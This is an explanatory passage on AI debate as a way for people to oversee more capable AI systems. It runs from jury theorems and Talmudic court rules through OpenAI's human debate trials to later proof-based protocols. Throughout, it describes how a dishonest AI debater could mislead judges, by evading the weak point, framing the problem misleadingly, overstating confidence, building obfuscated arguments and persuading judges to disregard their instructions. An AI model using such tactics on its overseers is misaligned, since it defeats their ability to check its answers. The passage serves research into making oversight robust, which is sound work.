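| Condition | Change in experts' honesty | Change in listeners' accuracy |
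|---|---|---|
| Competition only | – | +14 (not significant) |
| $15 fine for every lie | +44 | +56 |
| $1 fine for every lie | +41 | +51 |
| 50% chance of a check, no fine | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

The $1 fine worked almost as well as the $15 fine, even though an expert could earn up to $5.50 by misleading everyone. But the experimenters could fine every lie only because they knew the answers. A developer could likewise penalise AI debaters for lying on questions with known answers, and would then have to hope that they were also honest on other questions.

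When the experts exchanged reasons, the expert who profited from the listeners' mistakes lied every time, yet the listeners still did much better. They could probably check some of the reasons themselves, which is more difficult when the questions are harder. In *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), exchanging reasons closed the gap between listeners who were weak at mathematics and those who were strong, but the two groups together still did worse on hard questions than on easy ones.

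### Majority votes and shared mistakes

A jury also has several members, unlike a single judge. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority vote can be more reliable than any one voter. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than any one judge.

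As the number of judges grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and zero if each is more likely to be wrong. Both results assume that the judges' votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee this, because jurors hear the same witnesses. A convincing witness who lies may mislead most of the jurors.

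For example, suppose that 80% of cases are ordinary and 20% are misleading, and that each judge is right 70% of the time in ordinary cases and 20% of the time in misleading ones. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. A very large panel would decide nearly all the ordinary cases correctly and nearly all the misleading ones wrongly, so its accuracy could not rise above about 80%. A panel of AI judges would have the same problem if a debater learned to make more cases misleading.

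Discussion makes jurors' judgements more dependent on each other, and Hedden argues that jurors should vote or average their estimates without free discussion. He cites a study of mock juries in which discussion improved jurors' memory only slightly but raised their confidence whether or not they were right. His proposal would remove the errors that jurors pass on to each other, but not those they all get from the same witness.

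### Why a unanimous court might acquit

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about AD 200, describes capital trials before a court of 23 judges, or 71 for the gravest matters. A majority of one is enough to acquit, but a conviction needs a majority of two. The trial opens with arguments for the defence, and a judge who has voted to convict may switch to acquittal but not the reverse. The junior judges vote first so that they do not simply follow their seniors.

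The Babylonian Talmud, a later work that discusses the Mishnah, adds that if all the judges vote to convict, the defendant goes free. The twelfth-century scholar Maimonides explained that somebody on the court has to argue for the defendant, and when the vote is unanimous, nobody has.

Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, offers a different explanation, in which the rule protects against capture. A ruler or a powerful litigant may have bribed or threatened the court, and a captured court convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty. Let *λ* be the probability of capture, *n* the number of judges and *p* the probability that each judge on a free court is right. A unanimous conviction is then more likely for a guilty defendant than for an innocent one by a factor of

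[(1 − *λ*)*p*ⁿ + *λ*] / [(1 − *λ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *λ*]

If even one judge votes to acquit, the court must be free. With *k* votes to convict, the factor is then (*p*/(1 − *p*)) raised to the power 2*k* − *n*.

Suppose that 23 judges are each right 60% of the time and that one court in a hundred is captured. A vote of 22 to 1 is about 5,000 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. A vote of 23 to 0 is almost equally likely either way, so it is practically no evidence of guilt.

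This result depends heavily on assuming that free judges make independent errors. In the example, a free court would convict a guilty defendant unanimously only about eight times in a million, so almost every unanimous conviction comes from a captured court. Real judges who see the same strong evidence would agree far more often, and their agreement would be evidence of guilt. A lone dissent would also be less informative if the other 22 judges had all believed the same lying witness.

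The Talmudic rule deters a ruler from capturing the court only if faking a dissent is expensive. Suppose a conviction is worth 8 to the ruler and capturing the court costs 5. Capture is then worthwhile under an ordinary majority rule. Under the Talmudic rule, the ruler also needs one judge to vote to acquit. If arranging that vote costs 4, the total of 9 exceeds the gain, but if it costs 1, the total is 6 and capture is still worthwhile. Dewan argues that faking a dissent is expensive because a conviction with a dissent leaves the ruler more exposed to a rival who bribes judges to switch sides. But a ruler who already controls all 23 judges might simply order one of them to dissent.

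In Dewan's model, free judges can also adapt their votes to the rule. If the first 22 have voted to convict and the last judge also believes the defendant is guilty, that judge must vote to acquit, because a unanimous vote to convict would free the defendant. The lone dissent then doesn't show that any judge doubted the defendant's guilt.

### What AI debate could borrow from the courts

The rules of evidence also need someone to enforce them in AI debate, and how well they transfer is again an inference. A disclosure rule is meant to stop debaters from misleading with selected truths. In the reading experiments by Michael and colleagues, an expert who quoted the character's vow to stay would also have to quote the later departure. An opponent who has read the story can report a breach, but if only one debater has read it, nobody may notice.

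AI developers have an advantage over courts here because they can record every document a debater opens. A second system could search those documents for passages that contradict the debater's case. The search would miss unfavourable conclusions that the debater reached by itself and left out of its answers, and somebody would still have to recognise which passages matter.

To exclude prejudicial style, a separate AI system could act as the trial judge and remove insults, padding or inaccurate quotations before the judge of the debate sees them. These faults are fairly easy to recognise, but it is much harder to filter out a technically accurate argument that will mislead this particular judge. A filter no more capable than the judge will probably be misled too, but a more capable one could slant the debate, so developers would need a way to supervise it as well.

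A rule against perjury works where somebody can check the claim, as with quotations. Rules on perjury and disclosure do not help against an obfuscated argument if the proposer does not know where the error is, because it is not lying about the error and has nothing to disclose. Developers can question copies of an AI debater separately, as courts do with witnesses, but copies of the same model may invent the same false details without communicating.

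Fluet and Lanzi's model suggests that a proposer should be able to explain its answers after a critic cross-examines it. Otherwise, the critic can gain by asking questions that make honest and dishonest proposers look equally bad.

The Talmudic rule that a unanimous conviction leads to acquittal transfers poorly to AI debate. A criminal court that distrusts a conviction can acquit, and the law treats a wrongful acquittal as less serious than a wrongful conviction. In a debate between two answers, rejecting the one every judge preferred would mean accepting the one no judge preferred. The rule would make sense only if judges could leave the question undecided, and even then it would discard the clearest correct answers along with the most successful deceptions.

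## Human tests of AI debate rules, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested rules for AI debate on questions whose answers they knew, and changed the rules when dishonest debaters found ways to win. Courts have little evidence to guide changes to their own rules, because they rarely find out which of their verdicts were wrong. In the OpenAI tests, people played the debaters as well as the judge, because language models could not yet argue well enough.

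### First trials

For their first test, Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argued about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. Both debaters could see the photograph, but the judge could not. Each debater could reveal one pixel to the judge during the debate. One debater had to lie, because otherwise both might have told the truth out of habit.

Revealing one pixel can test a claim about a larger part of the image. If the honest debater says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the liar has to explain the green some other way, perhaps as a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that a blade of grass would continue above or below the spot. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it. In informal play, the honest side usually won.

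*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns against concluding much from this. A judge could tell each debater to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible, and a person inventing details would soon struggle, but an AI system might not.

The same paper describes debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In an early one, the layperson present believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions throughout. Other judges then read the transcript, so that hesitation or tone of voice could not give the liar away.

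### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. Such puzzles need little mathematics but confuse people who know little physics.

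Barnes and colleagues had team members and hired contractors debate in pairs, with one person arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The first judges were workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and they tended to rush. The team then tried smarter, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but they were not reliable either. The team stopped comparing average accuracies and set a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. They wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, which a small improvement in average accuracy would not have shown.

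In August 2020, Barnes advertised for dishonest debaters who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that a dishonest strategy should win. The advertisement offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, but mentioned prizes for dishonest debaters only as a possible later step. An AI debater in training would have a much stronger incentive than these dishonest debaters to find a lie that wins.

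The team also began to screen its judges. A judge had to correctly answer all five questions in a test of attention and critical reasoning, and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

### Evading the weak point

In the early debates, the two sides alternated statements of up to 350 characters with no other structure. The dishonest debater often won by keeping the discussion away from the flaw in its argument. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest side asked whether the answer would change if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side understood the question but asked what it meant, and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

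A more careful judge would not have solved this. As Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021), when two physicists each accuse the other of a mistake, a listener who knows no physics cannot tell which mistake to look into, although the debaters often can.

The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, each side supports its position with two to four short claims, then objects to parts of the other side's argument. Each side can accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. The debate ends when no challenged objection remains or after a fixed number of rounds. The judge decides who won the last round, and that side wins the debate.

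The team drew on complexity theory and its own failed debates, so parallels with older rules are an inference. Tibetan debate also requires a defender who rejects a conclusion to say which premise he denies. In Nyāya debate, a debater could lose for being evasive, but only if a judge recognised the evasion. A debate in rounds leaves less room to evade.

Somebody still has to choose which objection to pursue. If the two sides take turns at random, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same pointless question, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can check. A debate without a result is almost as bad as a wrong verdict, because a method that mostly produces draws is useless. The team therefore deducted points from a debater's score for each choice it made. If winning is worth 100 points and each choice loses 5, an honest debater who needs six choices to reach an obvious error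 loses 30 points and gains 100. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds an error. The deduction works like a mild version of the Nyāya penalty for alleging a fault where there is none.

The judge was also told to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. The judge can then look for one proven lie instead of weighing two whole cases, and can accept whatever both sides agree on. Barnes and colleagues saw a problem for training, because if only complete honesty wins reliably, two debaters who both lie get no reward for lying a little less. A commenter replied that the debater who lies more often would probably be caught first, and so would lose more often. However, this works only if judges punish lies about minor points, and the commenter expected a debater caught in such a lie to argue that the point was irrelevant.

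### Misleading frameworks

A dishonest debater could also win without making a false claim, by breaking the problem down in a misleading way. The honest debater then spent the debate attacking that breakdown, and did worse than when presenting their own argument. In the new format, both sides therefore write at the same time, and each makes its own case and attacks the other's.

This did not help when the fault lay in what the claims together seemed to imply. Suppose a debater argues that one town is safer than another because it had 10 burglaries last year and the other had 20. Both figures are correct, but the second town has ten times as many residents. If the next round must be about one of the claims, the honest debater has nothing false to attack. Barnes and Christiano describe the fix, which added a question to every round: given everything both sides have said, which answer is better?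 The honest debater can choose that question for the next round and bring up the number of residents. A Tibetan defender can similarly accept the reason but deny the rule that connects it to the conclusion.

### Claims that are neither true nor false

The first rules treated each round as a dispute about whether a claim was true. But "The king of France is bald" is hard to call true or false, because France has no king. Aristotle would probably have let the answerer object that "Is the king of France bald?" was two questions in one. The team instead had the debaters give competing answers to a question, and asked the judge which was better. A debater could then answer "France has no king", which is better than "yes" or "no".

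The change also allowed debaters to admit uncertainty, but this let a dishonest debater win by being overconfident. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If whoever was closer to the truth wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 points on the honest one in each of the 98 cases and loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, ending almost nine points behind after 100 debates.

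If judges are asked to choose the "better" answer, debaters can argue about the consequences of the verdict. Barnes told Filan about a student debating contest in which one team argued that the judges should favour its answer because this would make debating more fun and so benefit students. An AI debater might similarly persuade a judge that following the instructions would do harm. Barnes said the research team had assumed judges would follow the instructions.

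One commenter on the 2020 progress report worried more broadly that training would produce systems good at convincing people, whether or not what they said was true. Another shared this worry but thought only experiments with many debates and judges could settle the question.

### Questioning a copy from earlier in the debate

Dividing debates into rounds made it easier for a dishonest debater to change a word's meaning to suit whichever claim was under attack. Requests for clarification often came too late, because by then the dishonest debater knew which claim was in dispute.

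Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need before the start, but nobody can prepare for every question an opponent might ask. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that does not know what happened later. This is possible with an AI system because developers can save its state and run it again. The team called it cross-examination, and it works as follows:

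1. When a debater makes a statement, the developers save a copy of it at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent asks the copy what the statement meant. The copy knows nothing that happened after it made the statement.
3. The opponent can ask several fresh copies the same question, perhaps ten of them, and the copies cannot communicate.
4. The opponent decides which claim to attack and can quote an answer to the judge.

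The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes it.

In the earlier iceberg example, the dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its "displacement" increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The honest debater asks a saved copy whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air.

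- **If the copy says the ice alone,** the displacement does increase. But the air no longer takes up space under the water, so the total need not increase and nothing has to spill. The honest debater attacks the inference.
- **If the copy says the ice and the air,** the displacement does not increase. The honest debater attacks that claim.
- **If different copies give different answers,** the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. If each copy answers at random, the chance that all ten agree is one in 512.
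- **If the copies refuse to answer,** the honest debater can rephrase the question and then quote the refusals. The team only hoped that this would be enough.

The closest older parallel to questioning a saved copy of a debater is Daniel's separate questioning of the two elders. A court can keep two witnesses apart, but it cannot question one witness as she was before she heard the objections. Saved copies also solve Aristotle's problem with distinctions drawn late, because a copy answers without knowing which meaning would help. This is the only one of the team's main fixes that depends on copying a debater. People could use the rounds, charges and scoring in their own debates, though Barnes doubted that politicians would agree to them.

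Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination in theory extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 2ⁿ steps, and the computer's memory at any one step is too large for the judge to read. Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater can describe the memory vaguely and later choose whichever exact contents are convenient. With it, a copy of the dishonest debater saved at the start must give the value of any bit it is asked about, without knowing which part of the calculation is in dispute. If the copy answers consistently, it has in effect committed itself to every step, and the honest debater can keep halving the disputed stretch until one false step remains.

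The proof also assumes that the honest debater can predict how the copies will answer. The team argued that the two debaters would be copies of the same model, so each would know everything the other knew. A commenter objected that two copies working on separate puzzles would learn nothing about each other's puzzle. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their trained parameters.

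The team needed a substitute that worked with human debaters. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could replay the debate from the earlier round, which required good faith from both sides. In the other, each debater had a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question. If the opposing team suspected that an answer had changed to suit the situation, the teammate answered the same question. A member of the opposing team then tried to guess which answer was the teammate's, and won the debate by guessing correctly. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should challenge an answer this way.

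### An error that nobody could find

The next problem appeared when Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. For the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and its water would squirt further. Playing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this conclusion was wrong but could not find the flaw in the argument.

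The judge might have preferred the simpler argument about perpetual motion, but would have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, which the debate rounds were supposed to make unnecessary.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a general method for constructing such obfuscated arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. Either A is false, or A is true and "A implies F" is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. If neither debater knows whether A is true, neither knows which assertion is false. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

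None of the rules stops this:

- **Rounds** let the honest debater choose what to examine next, but it does not know which assertion to choose.
- **Charges** make matters worse, because it pays for each choice and usually finds nothing.
- **The extra question about implications** does not help, because the assertions really would imply F if they were all true.
- **Cross-examination** exposes debaters who change their meaning, and this one can answer every question consistently.

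The team also could not ban long arguments, because honest arguments can be long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics puzzles, and each reached around 30 steps before it was half written. Experts often know an answer from experience and have to build a much longer argument for someone without that experience.

A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was suspicious. The reply was that the suspicion might rest only on a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that one approach is cleaner than another. Another commenter proposed that both sides write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and debate was supposed to handle much longer ones.

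The evidence for the problem is fairly thin. Neither of the team's reports gives win rates, and when a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that the team had become pessimistic after writing and reviewing a number of these arguments, and would like somebody to test the problem properly. Barnes added that people failing to produce convincing obfuscated arguments in such a test might not be reassuring, because people do not usually argue this way and an AI trained to debate could become very good at it.

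## Debate protocols with proofs against obfuscated arguments

After 2020, researchers also studied obfuscated arguments mathematically. To prove that a set of debate rules works, they have to define exactly what the debaters and the judge can do. They usually model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The debaters are AI systems that have learned to predict the oracle's answers. The debaters can consult their own predictions as often as they like, but each question to a person takes time and money.

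### Writing out the whole argument

One way to stop a debater from hiding an error is to make it write everything down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, turned this idea into a protocol:

1. The proposer writes out its complete argument in steps that a person could judge.
2. The critic accepts the argument or names one step that it considers wrong.
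3. The judge checks only that step.

The motivating example is a long legal contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. Reading the whole contract for each round of training feedback would take a lawyer far too long, but in a debate the lawyer reads only the disputed passage. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is. An honest debater needs little more computing power than is required to write out the argument, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

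In the false proof that a large number is prime, the proposer could no longer rely on 1,000 wide ranges, because no person can judge whether such a range contains a factor. It would have to rule out every possible factor separately, which would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps for a number as large as RSA-2048, too many to ever finish.

An honest proposer faces the same limit, so the protocol works only for arguments short enough to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare the requirement to asking a programmer for documentation so complete that it answers every plausible criticism in advance. A very capable AI system may also reach answers that have no human-checkable argument of manageable length.

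People sometimes disagree in their judgements, so the full version of doubly-efficient debate uses probabilities. In one example, an AI system acting as the proposer reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out a study because the study's method is flawed, and predicts that three quarters of human raters would see the flaw. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study. The proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

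This version needs an extra condition because, in an argument with a million steps, an error of one in a million in each probability might add up to a wrong conclusion, and no group of raters could measure errors that small. The theorem therefore works well only for arguments whose conclusion changes little when all the probabilities change slightly, known as a Lipschitz condition. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and developers can raise this by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

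Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) checked a version of this theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The number of human judgements is constant but can still be large. If the conclusion can shift by no more than the individual probabilities do, the protocol as written requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version would probably use far fewer, but the proof does not cover such a version.

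### Estimating instead of locating the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets the proposer divide its argument again, so nobody has to write it out in full. The critic, whom they call the estimator, no longer has to say which sub-claim is false. It only says how likely each one is to be true:

1. The proposer states whether the original claim is true, and the critic gives a probability that it is.
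2. The proposer divides the claim into sub-claims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The proposer picks one sub-claim and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. This sub-claim becomes the new claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

The critic loses whatever the proposer gains. The proposer earns a small reward at the start if the critic's estimate agrees with its answer. After that, it can gain only by catching the critic in an error. Each round compares the critic's probability for a claim with the probability implied by the critic's estimates for the sub-claims. If the two differ, the proposer gains if it correctly named the direction of the error and loses otherwise. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the critic's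 estimates.

Suppose the proposer offers the false primality proof with 1,000 ranges. The critic knows from a fast test that the number is not prime, so it gives the claim a probability of zero. It then says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim therefore has a 99.9% chance of being true, which is consistent with the whole claim having no chance. If the critic had treated the sub-claims as independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true would have been 37% instead of zero, and the proposer could have exploited the mismatch.

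The proposer now has to pick a sub-claim and bet that the 99.9% figure is wrong, so it is the one who needs to locate the error. In an obfuscated argument it cannot, because it does not know where the factor is either. If it picks a range at random and says "too low", it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, so on average it gains nothing.

The critic can say that there is a fault somewhere without identifying it, which the Nyāya rules do not allow. The critic's score depends on how accurate that doubt is.

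Code review works similarly. In the earlier example of the giant function, a reviewer who cannot find a bug can still give a low probability that the function works. The programmer then has to supply enough tests that the function probably works even if the reviewer doubts any one of them.

### When an honest proposer can win

A dishonest critic can give the same estimates when the number really is prime. All 1,000 sub-claims are then true, and the proposer can safely say "too low" about any of them, but it gains only 0.001. The critic avoided giving up the starting reward by denying the claim, which can easily be worth more than 0.001, so the critic can benefit from lying.

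To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) assume that the honest proposer has a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if the following holds for every error rate *ε*: whenever each sub-claim is wrong with a probability of at most *ε*,

*P*(conclusion is wrong) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

The argument with 1,000 ranges has a *ρ* of 1,000. If each sub-claim has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion may have a 100% chance of being wrong, because the errors can be arranged so that exactly one sub-claim is wrong in every case.

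Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find it effective. To overturn the majority, 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong. A critic who denies the conclusion must therefore be off by at least 17/66, or about 26%, on at least one study. This gives a *ρ* of about 4.

The table shows what an honest proposer would earn when *ρ* is 4 and the claim is divided into sub-claims once. The starting reward is worth 1/16, a mismatch between the critic's estimates is worth up to 1/4, and the human judgement is worth up to 1.

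| What the critic does | Starting reward | Mismatch | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives honest estimates | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Denies the claim but is honest about the 66 studies | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Denies the claim and spreads its doubt over the 66 studies | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Denies the claim and spreads its doubt over the 1,000 ranges | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

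A critic that lies loses about four times as much as an honest one against the argument from studies, but almost nothing against the argument from ranges. The possible reward grows by a factor of *ρ* each round, so catching the critic late still makes up for everything the proposer lost earlier.

A dishonest proposer gains nothing from an unstable argument, because the critic can still beat it. Developers can therefore use the protocol without knowing which arguments are stable, but some honest proposers will lose.

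An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error. The July 2026 revision defines stability in terms of how often each sub-claim is wrong overall, while the earlier version used how often it is wrong given the others.

### Why the 2025 guarantee is weak

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. If training succeeds, the proposer answers all but a small share of them correctly. The reward in a single debate is only loosely related to whether the proposer's answer was right, so a judge cannot use it to decide whether to accept that answer. But developers can tell from the proposer's average reward whether training has worked.

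The guarantee also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. For every dishonest proposer there is a critic that beats it, but different proposers may require different critics, just as rock, paper and scissors each lose to a different move. The critic therefore has to keep adapting as the proposer changes, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer.

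The proof shows that a suitable critic exists, but not how to find one. Nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct the critic, because every step requires the true answers. The critic may also have to be very large, because it must assign a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. For *q* sub-claims, the bound on its size contains a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, which is about a billion when there are ten sub-claims. In a simple case like the 1,000 ranges, one sentence can describe all the probabilities, so the critic doesn't need to list them. Experiments are needed to determine whether training can find good critics for realistic arguments.

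### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It replaces the critic's estimates with a calculation and a random draw. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for getting from sub-claims to a conclusion, such as a majority vote, and on a limit *ρ* for how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then proceeds as follows:

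1. The proposer divides its claim into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. If the marks do not lead to its own conclusion, it loses.
2. The critic calculates how easily errors in the marks could overturn the conclusion. If the result is above the limit, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic draws one sub-claim at random, and the proposer has to divide and defend its answer to that one.
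4. After a fixed number of divisions, a person judges the claim that remains. The proposer wins if its mark was right.

In one example, an AI agent has written a social science paper, and the debate concerns one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone would accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50.

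If the proposer says that 66 papers support the assumption but no majority actually does, at least 17 of the 66 marks must be false. By picking one of the 66 at random, the critic has at least a 17/66 chance (slightly more than 1/4) of finding a false one, even without knowing which marks are false.

If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false mark would overturn the majority, and a random check would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. With a limit of 4, the proposer loses before anyone has opened a paper. Like *naqḍ* in Islamic disputation, this objection rejects a proof as a whole without locating an error, but the critic supports it with a calculation. The judge can confirm the calculation without knowing any social science, so this ground of defeat is much easier to enforce than most of the historical ones.

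To cover rules other than a simple majority, Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. The critic gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. Every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

sensitivity = min ∑ *t*ᵢ, with ∑ *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of errors that overturns the conclusion

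The critic then draws each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the false marks together weigh at least 1, so the critic draws one of them with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

With 66 supporting papers, each has a weight of 1/17, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each has a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50. In the primality proof, each of the 1,000 ranges has a weight of 1. These sensitivities are also the values of *ρ* at which the arguments are stable, because the two definitions are equivalent.

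The weights make the critic check the most important sub-claims most often. Suppose the conclusion also requires that the agent's own data are genuine. This sub-claim alone could overturn the conclusion, so it has a weight of 1 and raises the sensitivity to about 4.9. With a limit of 5, the critic would check the data about 20% of the time and any particular paper only about 1% of the time.

### How many checks it takes

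Long arguments need to be divided several times. If each claim is split into 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, there are 99³ = 970,299 small claims at the bottom. Suppose the proposer's original answer is false and the sensitivity never exceeds 4. Whenever a claim is false, a random draw from its sub-claims then picks a false one with a probability of at least 1/4. A single debate makes three such draws, so it catches the proposer with a probability of at least (1/4)³ = 1/64.

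An honest proposer never loses in this model, so a proposer that loses even once is not honest. Developers who ran 293 debates about the same question would have a 99% chance of exposing a false answer. They would need at most 293 human judgements, compared with 970,299 for a complete check.

Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement here, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 small claims. AI systems could probably do this. At ten levels there would be about 9 × 10¹⁹ claims, too many even for them, while 4¹⁰ is only about a million. The new protocol therefore reduces the debaters' work but adds some for the judge.

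Li and colleagues prove that their protocol is correct in the worst case, meaning that the result holds for each individual question as long as the debate runs often enough. They also prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, so each debater does best by being honest whatever its opponent does. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but four of them then proved otherwise for this class of problems.

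The critic only has to calculate the sensitivity and draw a sub-claim at random, and neither task requires any knowledge of the subject.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the critic. They consider it unrealistic to assume that two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Instead, a single AI system sends the judge short checksums of its answers, which make it hard to change the answers later, and the judge then checks a few answers at random. This works if the conclusion would still hold when a small share of the answers, anywhere in the argument, were wrong. A random check across all 99 papers would find a false mark 17% of the time, compared with 26% for a critic who checks only the 66 that matter.

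Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. If the sensitivity is at least *ρ* at each of *d* levels, the judge and an honest critic together need on the order of *ρ*ᵈ human judgements, even if both can see the whole argument. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, they need at least 52 judgements to be right 90% of the time. The bound includes judgements that the critic only predicts, so doubly-efficient debate does not contradict it.

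### What the proofs assume about human judgement

The lower bound applies only if human judgement is treated as a black box. In other areas of computer science, verifiers can achieve much more by examining the code that produces the answers. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because nobody can inspect a person's mind the way they can inspect code. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about people's judgements would help, or whether the critic could use its own knowledge of the subject.

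Their protocol also treats the final human judgement as correct. If the judge instead made a random mistake in 1% of debates, an honest proposer would have only a 5% chance of getting through 293 debates without a loss, so a single loss would no longer prove that the proposer was lying. A lying proposer might lose only about 2.5% of the time, and developers would need several hundred more debates to tell the two apart reliably. Asking several people about each final claim would reduce random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people share.

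The rule for combining sub-claims must also be sound, and Li and colleagues require that people can easily confirm that it is. In the example, everyone agreed that a majority of published papers would settle the matter. If researchers rarely publish negative results, that assumption may be false even though the proposer marked every paper correctly, and no number of random checks would reveal this.

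Even when the verdict is guaranteed to be correct, a debater can choose what else to communicate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that truthfully argues that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame.

### True claims with fragile proofs

Some true claims may have only fragile proofs. A mathematical proof usually needs every one of its steps, so if the proposer presents them all at once, the sensitivity equals the number of steps. With a sensitivity limit of 4, an honest proposer with a correct 100-step proof would lose.

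The proposer could try to get around the limit by repeatedly dividing the proof in half. A claim that rests on two necessary halves has a sensitivity of only 2, so the critic could not object. But a proof with 1,024 steps has to be halved ten times, so a single debate would have only a 1 in 1,024 (1/2¹⁰) chance of catching a false step, and random checks would not reduce the judge's work.

Fractional block sensitivity is a single measure that is low for both kinds of argument that Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could trust, small ones and robust ones. An argument with three necessary steps has a sensitivity of 3, and the one with 66 supporting papers has a sensitivity of about 4. Both would pass with a limit of 4. The lower bound confirms that a long, fragile argument takes a lot of work to check under any rules, as long as human judgement remains a black box.

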